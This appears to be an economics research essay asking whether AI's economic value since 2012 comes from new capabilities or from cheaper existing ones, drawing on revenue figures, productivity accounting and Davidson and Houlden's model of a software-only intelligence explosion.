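Nordhaus's approach also becomes less believable when extended to the whole economy. By official figures, US real wages rose 13-fold between 1800 and 1992. Nordhaus's speculative corrections for new and better goods raised that to 40-fold or 190-fold. Charles Hulten, who commented on the work, calculated that the higher figure would put average disposable income in 1800 at about $90 a year in 1991 dollars, which Bresnahan and Gordon reasonably find hard to believe.

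### Horses and GDP

Measuring how much AI has added to real GDP, which is an economy's output adjusted for price changes, may not be simpler than dividing up its gains. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, argues that new goods make real GDP a poor measure of quantity. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, he imagines an economy whose only consumer good is horses. Ten horses count as twice the consumption of five, so with enough horses, measured consumption can exceed any figure. But no number of horses would make their owner as well off as a middle-class American is today.

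Economists calculate real growth by averaging the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. When the quantity of one good rises tenfold and other quantities stay the same, total output rises by about 26% if the good accounts for a tenth of spending throughout, or 3.2-fold if it accounts for half. New goods start with almost no share of spending, so even very fast early growth hardly affects the total.

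Measured growth can therefore depend on the order in which products arrive. Trammell imagines a history of the United States that starts and ends exactly like the real one, except that the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. Measured growth over the whole period could be different, even though people ended up with the same things. The order wouldn't matter if everyone had the same unchanging tastes and spent the same fraction of income on each good however rich they became, but people don't behave this way.

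Trammell concludes that real GDP "is not a quantity." Anson Ho, the interviewer, replied that physicists also use quantities that depend on the path taken, such as work. That seems fair, but it doesn't help divide credit between inventions, because the same inventions could get different shares if they came in a different order.

### A task worth $20

The order of events makes the gains hard to divide even for a single task whose value is known exactly. Suppose a task is worth $20 to a user and no AI can do it. A new algorithm then makes it possible at a cost of $50, so the user doesn't buy it. Later efficiency gains lower the cost to $5. If the developer charges only that cost, the user now gains $15 each time.

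That $15 gain requires both the new algorithm and the efficiency gains. With the algorithm alone, the service costs $50, which is more than the task is worth, but without the algorithm there would be no service to make cheaper.

One could attribute all $15 to efficiency, the last step, since the gain appeared only when the cost fell. Simply tracking users' gains over time and attributing each increase to whatever changed that year gives this result. One could instead attribute all $15 to the new capability, the first step, since the later savings would have been useless without it.

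One argument for giving each step $7.50 is that this split is fair in the sense that it doesn't depend on which discovery came first. Suppose developers had found a way to run any model at a tenth of the cost before they invented the new algorithm. The task would have cost $5 from the start, and the whole gain would have come with the algorithm. Averaging each step's contribution over the two possible orders gives $7.50 each, which game theorists call the Shapley value. This rule is still a convention, because all three rules fit the same prices and sales, so market data can't show which is right.

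Now add an old task, which AI could already do at the start of the period, and suppose its cost falls from $2 to $0.20. Each use saves $1.80, and efficiency gets the credit under every rule. The share of the total gain that goes to new capabilities then depends on the rule and on how often people do each task:

| Rule | One old task per new task | Ten old tasks per new task |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the last step | 0% | 0% |
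| Credit the first step | 89% | 45% |
| Credit each step equally | 45% | 23% |

Both tasks became ten times cheaper, so an index of costs alone would show the same progress for each.

The table also leaves out the extra uses from lower prices. Suppose people did the old task 10 times at $2 and would do it 30 times at $0.20, with demand following a straight line between those prices. The 20 extra uses are worth another $18, which doubles the gain from the old task to $36. Like the $20 task when it cost $50, these extra uses were already within AI's abilities but too expensive to be worthwhile. They count as efficiency gains only because AI could do the old task before the period began. Starting the period later would turn more of today's new capabilities into old tasks and shift credit toward efficiency.

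How to divide the gains is less disputable when someone buys a capability at its initial price. A user who values the new task at $60 gains $10 when it costs $50 and another $45 when the cost falls to $5. Any rule for dividing the $55 should then credit the new algorithm with at least $10. Purchases at high early prices are therefore good evidence that a capability had value before anyone made it cheaper.

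### Dividing US growth

In *How Destructive is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019) attempt a related split for the whole US economy. They divide productivity growth from 1983 to 2013 among new products, firms' improvements to their own products, and improvements that let one firm displace another. No dataset follows products across the whole economy, so they infer the split from employment at private firms outside farming.

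They reasoned that each kind of innovation leaves a different pattern in hiring. A firm that takes over a rival's product tends to grow a lot while the rival shrinks or closes, whereas a firm that improves its own product usually grows only a little. Because average firm size stayed fairly stable, they took growth in total employment as a sign that the number of products was growing. They built a model economy with all three kinds of innovation and adjusted it to match ten features of the data, such as the share of workers at new firms and how often large and small firms closed.

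In the working-paper version, Garcia-Macia and colleagues attribute most growth to firms improving what they already sold (figures rounded):

| Source of growth | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms improving their own products | 59% | 64% | 73% |
| Displacing rivals' products | 28% | 28% | 23% |
| New products | 13% | 9% | 5% |

The evidence doesn't show that new capabilities probably account for only 5–13% of the gains from AI, partly because the split is sensitive to the data. When Garcia-Macia and colleagues adjusted the employment figures for 2003–2013 using productivity in manufacturing, the share from displacing rivals rose from 23% to 49%, and the share from firms' improvements to their own products fell from 73% to 41%.

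A bigger problem is that the categories don't separate new capabilities from lower costs. In slides for a 2017 talk, Garcia-Macia and colleagues list new iPhones as improvements on older iPhones, and Apple's success against BlackBerry and Nokia as displacement. Both categories can include phones that did things no earlier phone could. The researchers also treat a new shop as an innovation even if its advantage is that it runs more efficiently and charges less. If an AI company replaced its model with a smarter one or an equally good one at half the price, either change could count as an improvement to its own product. Their method attributes only 3% of growth in information technology between 1993 and 2003 to new products, even though the web spread during that decade, so it presumably doesn't measure new capabilities in the ordinary sense.

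The order problem also applies to Garcia-Macia and colleagues' calculation, but has little effect on their results. They note that their growth equation has no unique decomposition. They calculated what each kind of innovation would contribute by itself, and found very similar shares when they instead removed each one from the total. For the $20 task, the two methods give very different answers. Neither step contributes anything by itself, so the total credit under the first method is $0. Removing either step loses the whole $15 gain, so the total under the second is $30.

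### Two worlds that never existed

A usable estimate for AI would compare today's world with two hypothetical ones. In one, AI can do only what it could do in 2012, but at today's costs. In the other, AI has all of today's capabilities, but each task still costs what it did when AI could first do it.

In the example with ten old tasks for each new one, ignoring the extra uses, the old capability at today's cost is worth $18 more than at the start. Both capabilities at their first costs are worth nothing more, because nobody would pay $50 for the new task. Both capabilities at today's costs are worth $33 more, so $15 of the gain depends on having both the new capability and lower costs. Reporting that $15 separately seems better than splitting it by a rule and presenting the result as a measurement. New capabilities account for between 0% and 45% of the gain, depending on how much of the $15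 one credits to them.

Estimating the value of 2012 capabilities at today's costs would require guessing how people would use them. Bresnahan and Gordon point out that a car is worth much more once there are roads and petrol stations, and more still once people form habits around it. Image classifiers similarly gained value as more people carried cameras and stored photographs online. A fair comparison would keep those changes but remove products that people built around chatbots.

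The main difficulty in modeling a world with today's capabilities at their first cost is finding that cost. Companies often wait to sell a service until it is cheap enough to attract customers, so a capability that cost $50 in its first working version may enter the market at $15. Using $15 as the first cost would make the capability look valuable from the start. Researchers would also need to remove the savings from better chips, or they would count hardware progress as algorithmic progress.

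Keeping costs at their original level could also remove some of the capabilities. If a developer could afford to train the model behind the $50 task only because earlier methods had made training ten times cheaper, undoing those savings would leave no model to value. The comparison should therefore undo only later reductions in the cost of using each capability, and keep the training savings that made it possible.

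## What does the economic record since 2012 show?

Dividing AI's gains properly would require comparisons with hypothetical worlds that nobody can observe, so estimates rely on what AI companies earned and charged, and on economic growth. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) come fairly close to a split with a price index that separates falling list prices from rising capability. But their paper is a preliminary draft, and the index covers what developers charge for AI models, not what those models add to growth. Any bounds on AI's contribution to growth are therefore inferred from incomplete evidence, and they are quite different before and after 2022.

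### Jobs that software already did

Deep learning, the use of large neural networks that learn from data, grew quickly after AlexNet's success in 2012. Over the next ten years, most of the money made from it probably came from choosing which advertisements, videos and products to show people. Software already did this before 2012, using simpler statistical models to predict what people would click on or buy, and neural networks made those predictions more accurate.

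The table roughly classifies the five main commercial uses. The last column is a judgement, since companies rarely published how much each use earned.

| Use | Before deep learning | What deep learning changed | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Simple models predicted clicks | More accurate predictions | Existing job, done better |
| Recommendation | Software compared customers' purchases and ratings | Better predictions, partly from the content of videos and pictures | Existing job, done better |
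| Speech recognition | Dictation programs, telephone menus and the first version of Siri | Far fewer errors | Existing job, with some new uses |
| Translation | Free statistical translation online | More fluent text | Existing job, done better |
| Image recognition | Programs read digits and found faces in photographs | Reliable recognition of everyday objects and individual faces | Closest to a new capability |

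Image recognition is the strongest candidate for a new capability. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, note that recognising images was too hard for programmers to write out as rules. But earlier programs also learned from examples, and in 2011 the best of them had the right label among their five guesses for nearly three-quarters of ImageNet images.

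A small improvement on an existing task can earn nearly as much as a famous new product. Google's advertising revenue grew about fivefold between 2012 and 2022, to roughly $224 billion. Much of this growth came from smartphones, online video and more people using the internet, so it doesn't measure what better algorithms contributed. But if better predictions raised that revenue by 1%, they would bring in $2.2 billion a year. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*.

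These uses also depended on efficiency, because each prediction is worth very little. Suppose an advertising slot earns half a cent and the system scores 500 possible advertisements for it. Each score must cost less than a thousandth of a cent, or the slot loses money. Even a network that predicted clicks perfectly would have been too expensive to use at a cent per score.

Even the improvement in advertising may have been partly a new capability. A model that only adds up the effects of separate features, such as a person's age and the time of day, probably levels off as compute increases, because it can't learn what a video is about.

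### What the AI laboratories sell

Since 2022, a new group of companies has earned money directly from AI. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That was more than its $16.3 billion in revenue for the entire first half of the year (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*).

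Almost all of this revenue comes from capabilities that AI systems lacked in 2012. Epoch AI notes that before about 2020, they could not hold a long, coherent conversation. It is less clear how much of the revenue comes from capabilities added since 2022, because chatbots and tools that suggested the next line of code were already on sale by the end of that year. The clearest new capability since then is agentic coding, in which a model plans, writes and tests a program and fixes its own mistakes.

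Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Its annualised revenue passed $1 billion that November and $2.5 billion by February 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter growth at 45%, which implies total revenue of nearly $12 billion in the second quarter and a little under $5 billion in the first. The first-quarter figure is equivalent to between $18 billion and $19 billion a year, so Claude Code brought in about 13% of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026.

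Agentic coding probably brought in well over 13% of Anthropic's revenue. The company's largest source of revenue is its API, which other companies use to build products, including some coding agents. Anthropic has also released an agent for office work, Claude Cowork, and told US regulators that customers adopted it faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. But office users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. Capabilities that models lacked in 2022 could account for anywhere from 13% to nearly all of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, and the upper half of that range seems more likely.

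For the world as a whole, Bontadini and colleagues estimate revenue from several kinds of AI in 2025, relying heavily on industry forecasts:

| Source of revenue, 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| AI applications, models, tools and cloud services | $72 billion |
| AI agents inside established business software | $24 billion |
| Extra charges for AI features in established software | $110 billion |
| Older predictive machine learning inside business software | $150–200 billion |

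The first two rows consist mostly of things no AI could do in 2012. They make up 32–39% of the total if we leave out the extra charges, which partly reflect sellers' ability to raise prices. Counting all of those charges as revenue from new capabilities raises the range to 51–58%. These bounds are rough because some revenue may appear in more than one row and advertising doesn't appear at all. They are also going out of date quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year, nearly as much as the whole first row.

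### New models, or older ones for less?

Sales figures for each model would show whether customers mostly buy the newest capabilities or older ones at lower prices. List prices are weaker evidence, but they suggest that many customers want the newest capabilities.

For their index, Bontadini and colleagues collected the prices of 21 models from leading developers between March 2023 and March 2026, averaging each model's input and output prices. GPT-4 cost $45 per million tokens at launch, and a frontier model cost about $21 three years later. The fitted trend shows prices falling 24.5% a year, with a 95% interval from a 46% fall to a 6% rise.

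That is far slower than the fall in the price of a fixed level of performance, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 5-fold to 12-fold a year on two tests. Customers satisfied with slightly older capabilities had much cheaper options. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 at $1.37 per million tokens. Its capability score was within a few points of the score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model seven months earlier. If most buyers had wanted only that level of capability, developers would have struggled to keep charging frontier prices. This argument is limited because list prices don't measure how much customers bought.

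Bontadini and colleagues also divided each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The adjusted prices fell faster, by 38.5% a year. On a logarithmic scale, lower prices would account for about 58% of that fall and higher capability for about 42%.

This split means little, however, because the capabilities index has no natural zero. At the rates of progress the draft assumes, GPT-4 would score about 118 and a frontier model in March 2026 a little under 160, so capability would rise by about a third. Subtracting 100 from every score would leave the ranking of models and the gaps between them unchanged, but capability would then more than triple. The adjusted price in March 2026 would be about $16 on the first scale and less than $7 on the second. (The draft gives about $8, which doesn't seem to follow from its own formula.)

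Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter is further evidence that customers care about frontier capabilities. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, attributes it largely to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to OpenAI's. Customers who want only older capabilities shouldn't care much if a company falls slightly behind its best rival. But this is one person's interpretation, and Mowshowitz also mentions problems over data retention and a possible seasonal dip.

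Even customers who switch to the newest model may be doing so to save money. Anthropic told US regulators in a filing that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, Rijo reports. A customer with a fixed list of tasks could therefore do them for less by switching from Opus 5.

Suppose Anthropic's prices fell by 24.5% over the year in which its quarterly revenue rose twelvefold. Customers would then have bought roughly 16 times as many tokens. If lower prices alone caused this, each 1% price cut must have raised purchases by about 10%, which is implausibly large. Something else must have increased demand. Better models are the obvious candidate, along with customers gradually learning to use them and switching from rivals.

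If customers instead see a better model as more of the same service, the relevant price is the one for a fixed level of performance, which fell 5-fold to 12-fold. Each 1% cut then needs to raise purchases by only 2% to 2.5%, which is high but possible. The same sales are therefore evidence for new capabilities on the first view and for efficiency gains on the second. The first view seems closer to the truth for agentic coding, since buying more answers from a 2022 chatbot wouldn't have produced a tested program.

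### Half of productivity growth

If AI has made the economy more productive, the effect should eventually appear in output per hour worked. Growth accounting divides growth in output per hour into the part that comes from giving each worker more capital, such as machines or software, and the remainder, which is called growth in total factor productivity.

Bontadini and colleagues used this method to estimate how much software contributed to US growth. They defined software broadly, adding research and development on software to the programs that businesses buy or write. They then calculated two effects for 2017 to 2024:

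- The production effect is productivity growth in the software industries multiplied by their share of the economy. These industries made up about 6.3% of business output outside farming, and their productivity grew 5.6% a year, which contributed 0.37 percentage points to annual growth.
- The use effect is growth in software capital per hour worked, multiplied by the share of income that goes to the owners of that capital. Software capital grew nearly 10% a year and earned about 6.9% of income, which contributed another 0.67 points.

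Together, these come to about 1 percentage point a year, half of the 2% annual growth in output per hour. Software also accounts for half of the acceleration since 2012–2017, when output per hour grew only 0.8% a year.

This is strong evidence that software matters, but much weaker evidence about AI. Software also contributed half of growth in the earlier period (0.4 of 0.8 points). If AI had made software unusually important after 2017, one might have expected that share to rise. The software industries in the data also include newspaper publishing and data storage. Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that linking the acceleration to advances in AI would take further research.

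The economist Chad Syverson is more cautious in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an August 2026 review for the Economic Innovation Group. US output per hour grew about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and about 2.2% a year from mid-2022. If the faster rate lasted a decade, GDP per person would be about 7% higher than otherwise. But the acceleration began when AI investment was still small, so AI is unlikely to have been the only initial cause. Syverson suggests that a rise in new businesses and job changes during the pandemic may also have contributed, and thinks AI may be contributing by now.

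Syverson also compared sectors. Those that had adopted more AI by 2025 tended to have larger increases in their contribution to productivity growth, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail uses little AI but had one of the larger increases. Excluding it more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson warns that dropping a sector because it doesn't fit the pattern is risky.

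These findings are consistent with those of Bontadini and colleagues, because software can drive half of productivity growth while AI is still a small part of software. The two analyses also cover different periods. The average for 2017 to 2024 includes the pandemic, when productivity rose and then fell, a swing that Syverson attributes mostly to measurement problems.

### What the productivity figures mix together

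Neither analysis can separate algorithms from hardware. The value of software research includes the cost of researchers' computers, so a company that trains the same kind of model on ten times as many chips adds to software capital without improving its algorithms. Better hardware can also make software more useful, and some of that gain ends up in its users' productivity.

Economic accounts also mix new capabilities with lower costs. Suppose a firm spends $100 a year on software and the official price index for software halves. The accounts then record twice as much software for the same money. The index could have halved because the old program's price halved, or because statisticians judged a new program at the old price to be twice as good. If they don't notice the improvement, the accounts record no increase in software.

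The official US price index for software is based on input costs and the prices of products that don't change between periods. Bontadini and colleagues say in a 2026 draft that the index understates improvements in quality. A new capability is therefore less likely than a price cut to show up in official figures, so the absence of a visible gain from new capabilities is weak evidence that they contributed little.

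Other accounting rules hide some AI use. When a company pays for AI through the cloud, statisticians usually treat the payment as a current expense instead of capital, which understates how much AI capital the company uses. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) similarly points out that developers often record the cost of training a large model as a current expense.

Delays make the economic record even harder to interpret. Syverson describes a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity first understates the benefit of a new technology and later overstates it. A firm might pay staff for a year to reorganise its work around AI. The accounts include their pay as a cost but don't include the better organisation as output. When the firm's output later rises, productivity growth looks too fast because the accounts left out that investment. For earlier technologies, the period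 of understatement could last well over a decade. It would probably be longer for new capabilities than for efficiency gains, since a firm can switch to a cheaper version of a familiar program without reorganising anything.

A comparison with Europe shows how much software's contribution to productivity growth depends on adoption. From 2015 to 2019, software contributed 0.47 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in the United States and about 0.2 points in ten EU countries, according to Bontadini and colleagues. European firms could read the same research papers and download much of the same code, so most of the difference must have come from something other than the published algorithms.

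### Revenue, GDP and welfare

AI revenue can grow without any increase in GDP. If a law firm pays an AI company $100 for research its lawyers used to do, and charges its clients the same as before, the AI company's revenue rises by $100. But the law firm's contribution to GDP falls by $100, because GDP subtracts what businesses buy from one another. GDP rises only if the lawyers use the time they save to produce something else.

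AI can also raise GDP before anyone benefits from it, because building a data centre counts as investment. Rubinton and Patro (2026) point out in *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth* that AI was already affecting US GDP this way while economists still debated its effect on productivity. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, notes that imports, which include much of the equipment inside a data centre, have to be subtracted.

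Some estimates attribute a large share of recent growth to this spending, as in PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth*. JPMorgan's Michael Feroli objected that "you can't just take out AI and leave everything else unchanged," since the boom might be displacing other activity. Even a correct estimate would mostly measure how much companies spent on building AI, and wouldn't show whether they did so to offer new capabilities or to serve more users of existing ones.

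Revenue and GDP can understate welfare. Someone who would pay $60 for a $20 subscription gains $40 that appears in neither measure, and free chatbots bring in no subscription revenue. Advertising revenue can instead overstate welfare. If better targeting lets one shoe company take customers from another, the website that sells the advertisements earns more, while shoppers may gain very little. The large sums from advertising in the decade before 2022 could therefore exaggerate how much people benefited from deep learning in advertising compared with translation, which companies mostly gave away.

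### Cheaper AI, more spending

Epoch AI argues in an essay on DeepSeek that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while better algorithms were rapidly reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance. If algorithmic progress had mostly made a fixed set of tasks cheaper, one might expect companies to have spent less on computing.

The essay gives two reasons. Better algorithms make a large training run more worthwhile, and they make AI cheaper to use, so businesses can replace other inputs, especially labour, with AI. Whether total spending on AI rises depends on how readily businesses make that replacement. If the cost of AI halves and they use three times as much, they spend 50% more. If they use only 1.5 times as much, they spend 25% less.

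Many people made a similar argument by citing the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption. Epoch AI considers this a poor guide. In modern energy markets, greater efficiency usually reduces total use, and no economic law determines whether it will raise or lower total use in AI.

The history of computers supports this caution. The cost of computing fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006, after adjusting for inflation. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of US GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then declined as a share even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI attributes the decline to market saturation. A second mobile phone, for example, adds little for someone who already has one. New kinds of products can restart growth in spending when price cuts on existing ones no longer do.

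The best argument that new capabilities have driven AI's economic gains is that spending has kept rising because models keep becoming able to do work that customers will pay for, and developers are betting that this will continue. Anthropic alone had $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments in late 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Cheaper access to the chatbots of 2022 could hardly justify commitments on that scale. But enthusiasm about AI could have caused both the rising spending and the better algorithms, so the correlation doesn't prove that one caused the other.

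The best argument for efficiency is that most capabilities earn little until they become cheap. A $100 million training run would have cost about $24 billion without five years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year, assuming the same chip prices. That is more than Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026, and few companies would have tried it. AI also has to be cheap to use, particularly for agents, which may read and write millions of tokens to finish one task.

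A historical example from Bontadini and colleagues seems to support this. Steam engines improved steadily from the 1760s, but added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1800, because they were such a small part of the economy. Their contribution reached 0.29 points a year between 1830 and 1860. However, railways also spread in those decades, and locomotives did something that stationary engines in mines could not. Costs fell and a new use appeared in the same period, as has happened with coding agents.

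Since 2012, the frontier has never stopped advancing for several years while existing models kept getting cheaper. Such a period would help show whether efficiency or new capabilities are the main source of AI's economic value. If efficiency is the main source, revenue should keep growing as new customers find uses for cheap models, whereas if new capabilities are, spending should level off once most people have the models they need, as it did for computers after 2000.

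## Do capability gains make a software-only acceleration more likely?

The amount customers pay for an AI system doesn't show how much it would add to AI research, but forecasters sometimes infer one from the other. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that new capabilities are "much more important than pure efficiency gains", partly because they account for most of the growth in AI's economic importance over the past decade. It adds that developers generally get much more excited about improvements like OpenAI's GPT-4, which raised the level of performance, than about ones like GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly made an existing level cheaper.

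If the same is true in research, forecasts that count only efficiency gains will understate how much AI could speed up its own development. The size of the error depends on how many extra copies of an AI researcher would be as useful as making the existing copies smarter. In Davidson and Houlden's estimate, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on this number.

### Why the threshold is one

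In a software-only acceleration, AI systems improve AI software, which lets the same chips do more AI research and improve the software further. Progress would probably be faster than today's from the start because there would be many more researchers. Whether it would keep getting faster depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

Forethought illustrates this with a hypothetical AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers write the six papers in three months, and four researchers then write the 18 in four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling.

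Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The first takes two months, the second takes a month and a half, and the third takes about five weeks. If this continued forever, progress would become infinite within eight months, which is impossible, so the pattern must break down at some point. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because twice as many researchers then do twice as much work in the same time.

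The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. On the dividing line, r equals 1. In the long run, r is about 0.6 in the first example and 1.7 in the second.

The hypothetical researchers become cheaper but not more capable. Davidson and Houlden account for capability gains by converting them into the number of extra copies that would be equally useful. Forethought uses the same unit but acknowledges that it is "murkier" for the period before AI can do all of the research, which is the period all the data come from.

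### How quickly the doublings change

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses three parameters to determine the pace. The first, α, is the share of software progress that comes from research labour rather than computing power for experiments. The second, λ, reflects the limits to working in parallel, since a hundred researchers don't get results a hundred times as fast as one. The third, β, is how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

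Research effort is L^α × C^(1−α), where L is labour and C is experiment compute. Software S improves at a rate proportional to effort^λ × S^(1−β). AI does all the research, so L is proportional to S, while C stays fixed. Dividing the rate of improvement by S gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λα−β). Better software therefore speeds up growth through λα and slows it through β, and r is the ratio λα/β.

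If p = λα, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden's central values are 0.5 for α and 0.6 for λ, so p is 0.3. Doubling the number of AI researchers then makes progress only about 23% faster.

If r stays fixed, the eleventh doubling takes about 2.4 times as long as the first when r is 0.7, the same time when r is 1, and 0.3 times as long when r is 2.4. An r of 2.4 therefore means that each doubling takes only about 11% less time than the last, though people sometimes read it as meaning that each is 2.4 times as fast. Doubling times can change much more quickly with a different p. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 9% here, because the example leaves out diminishing returns to extra researchers, which effectively sets p to 1.

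In Davidson and Houlden's full model, r also falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero when no further improvement is possible. Any acceleration therefore ends eventually, though possibly after an enormous amount of progress.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden start from a measurement in image recognition and adjust it five times:

| r after the step | Adjustment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
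| 1.4 | None | Training efficiency doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled |
| 2.8 | Doubled for capability | Developers can use an efficiency gain to train a more capable model |
| 4 | Raised by 45% for post-training | The starting figure leaves out gains from fine-tuning, prompting and tools |
| 3 | Cut by a quarter for experiments | Researchers' computing power grew in the past but would now stay fixed |
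| 1.7 | Multiplied by 9/16 for hardware scale | Larger computers kept making new algorithms worth finding, and this would stop |
| 1.2 | Cut by 0.5 for worsening returns | Improvements become harder to find as software approaches its limits |

The starting figure comes from an analysis by Epoch, which gives a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought also lists Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data needed in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Image recognition is closer to modern AI than these are, but the figure for language models is unlikely to be exactly the same.

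Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter to account for experiments because they think the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown as fast as the supply of computing power, so researchers can't do many more of them than before. If growing compute contributed as much to past progress as growing headcount, they should have cut r by half. The final r would then be about 0.8, even with the doubling for capability.

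The downward correction for hardware scale is the ratio between two estimated halving times for image recognition, 9 months and 16 months. Only the 9-month estimate includes the moving frontier. Correcting for scale seems right, given how much of the transformer's advantage appeared only at large scale, but the size of the correction is much less certain because the two estimates may not really differ.

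To model worsening returns, Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limits and that r falls by the same amount with each order of magnitude of progress. They expected about three by 2030, which would lower r by 30%.

They then let r vary from 1.2 by up to a factor of three in either direction, from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a probability of nearly 60% that it exceeds 1. Their simulations also give a roughly 60% chance that AI improves as much in one year as it recently did in three, counting past progress from both software and compute. The chance of ten years' progress in one year is about 20%.

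### What the factor of 2 assumes

The doubling from 1.4 to 2.8 has two parts. If training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train a model with twice the effective compute. That model does better work per unit of compute, which is the capability part. It also needs about 1.4 times less compute to run than it would have under the old method, so the developer can increase the number of copies by half a doubling.

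Davidson and Houlden estimate that each doubling of training efficiency is worth 2 doublings of the number of copies in total. Toy machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden give more weight to the experiments. Half a doubling comes from running copies more efficiently, which leaves 1.2 from capability gains in the experiments and 2 in the human studies.

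The toy experiments at least study AI, but they are small. The number of copies that can replace a better model also depends on how easy the answers are to check. Research requires deciding which of many mediocre ideas deserves an expensive experiment, and extra copies might help with this much less than with a toy problem. In that case, 1.7 would be too low.

The human studies can show how much more an abler person produces, but applying this to AI requires an assumption about how much ability rises with training compute. Elsewhere in the paper, Davidson and Houlden mention a rough calculation in which doubling the computation in a person's lifetime of learning adds about 30 IQ points. That is the difference between an average person and someone in the top 2% or 3%, which seems like a lot for one doubling. If the assumption behind the human figure overstates the gain in ability per doubling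 by a factor of two, the capability part would fall from 2 to 1 and the total from 2.5 to 1.5. Productive people also tend to have better colleagues, more experience and more money for their work, so the studies may overstate the effect of ability.

One argument for a large factor is that the best human researchers seem to learn far more from each experiment than merely good ones, despite having similar training and brains of almost the same size. Small improvements in an AI system's judgement might therefore help as much as running many more copies of it. This is good evidence that there is room for better judgement, but weaker evidence that effective compute would supply it, because if the researchers' brains and training are so similar, something other than the amount of computation must explain the difference between them.

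The table shows how r changes with different factors. It keeps the other adjustments in proportion, including the final 30% cut, and uses the same threefold uncertainty in each direction. The last column compares the eleventh doubling with the first, using the central r and a p of 0.3.

| Factor for capability | Central r | Chance that r exceeds 1 | Length of the later doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
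| 1 | 0.6 | 27% | 4 times as long |
| 1.7 (toy experiments) | 1.0 | 51% | about the same |
| 2 (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 58% | 0.7 times as long |
| 2.5 (human studies) | 1.5 | 68% | half as long |
| 3 | 1.8 | 77% | 0.4 times as long |

The break-even factor is just under 1.7, so the toy experiments by themselves put r almost exactly at the threshold. Capability gains make acceleration more likely in this model, and raising the factor from 1 to 2 roughly doubles the chance. But the evidence isn't precise enough to tell whether r is above or below the threshold.

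The factor also affects the initial speed of progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that training efficiency has recently doubled every six months, and they use the factor of 2 to convert this into a doubling of software every three months. They then assume that AI able to do all the research would speed this up about eightfold. With r fixed at the values in the table, software would become about a thousand times better (ten doublings) in about 15 months at a factor of 1, three months at a factor of 2, and less than two months at a factor of 3. Software would improve this quickly even at a factor of 1, where progress is decelerating, so the initial jump in the research workforce matters as much as r in the first year.

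### A hundred million copies

We can roughly check the factor of 2 against another estimate that Davidson and Houlden cite. In that estimate, a million-fold increase in effective compute might bring 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A million-fold increase is 20 doublings, so at a factor of 2 it should be worth 40 doublings of software, or about a trillion times as many copies.

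The additional copies supply a factor of 1,000. In Davidson and Houlden's model, thinking four times as fast is as useful as having about ten times as many copies, because speed avoids the limits to parallel work. Greater capability would have to supply the remaining factor of about 100 million by making each copy as useful as 100 million less capable ones.

This is less absurd than it sounds. The conversion gives capability a high value partly because extra copies add so little in the model. If p is 0.3, running 100 million times as many copies would speed up research only about 250-fold, and any capability gain that doubles the pace of research counts as a tenfold increase in copies.

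In the cited estimate, the new AI systems exceed the best human experts by about three times as much as those experts exceed the median expert. If each of these three steps sped up research equally, each would need to do so about 6.3-fold to reach 250-fold. Some forecasters surveyed AI researchers on how much faster progress would be with top rather than median human research judgement, and got a central estimate of 3.7-fold. Using that for each step lowers the factor from 2 to about 1.6 and r to just under 1. Research judgement is only one part of capability, so the true figure could easily be higher, but this check doesn't suggest that 2 is too low.

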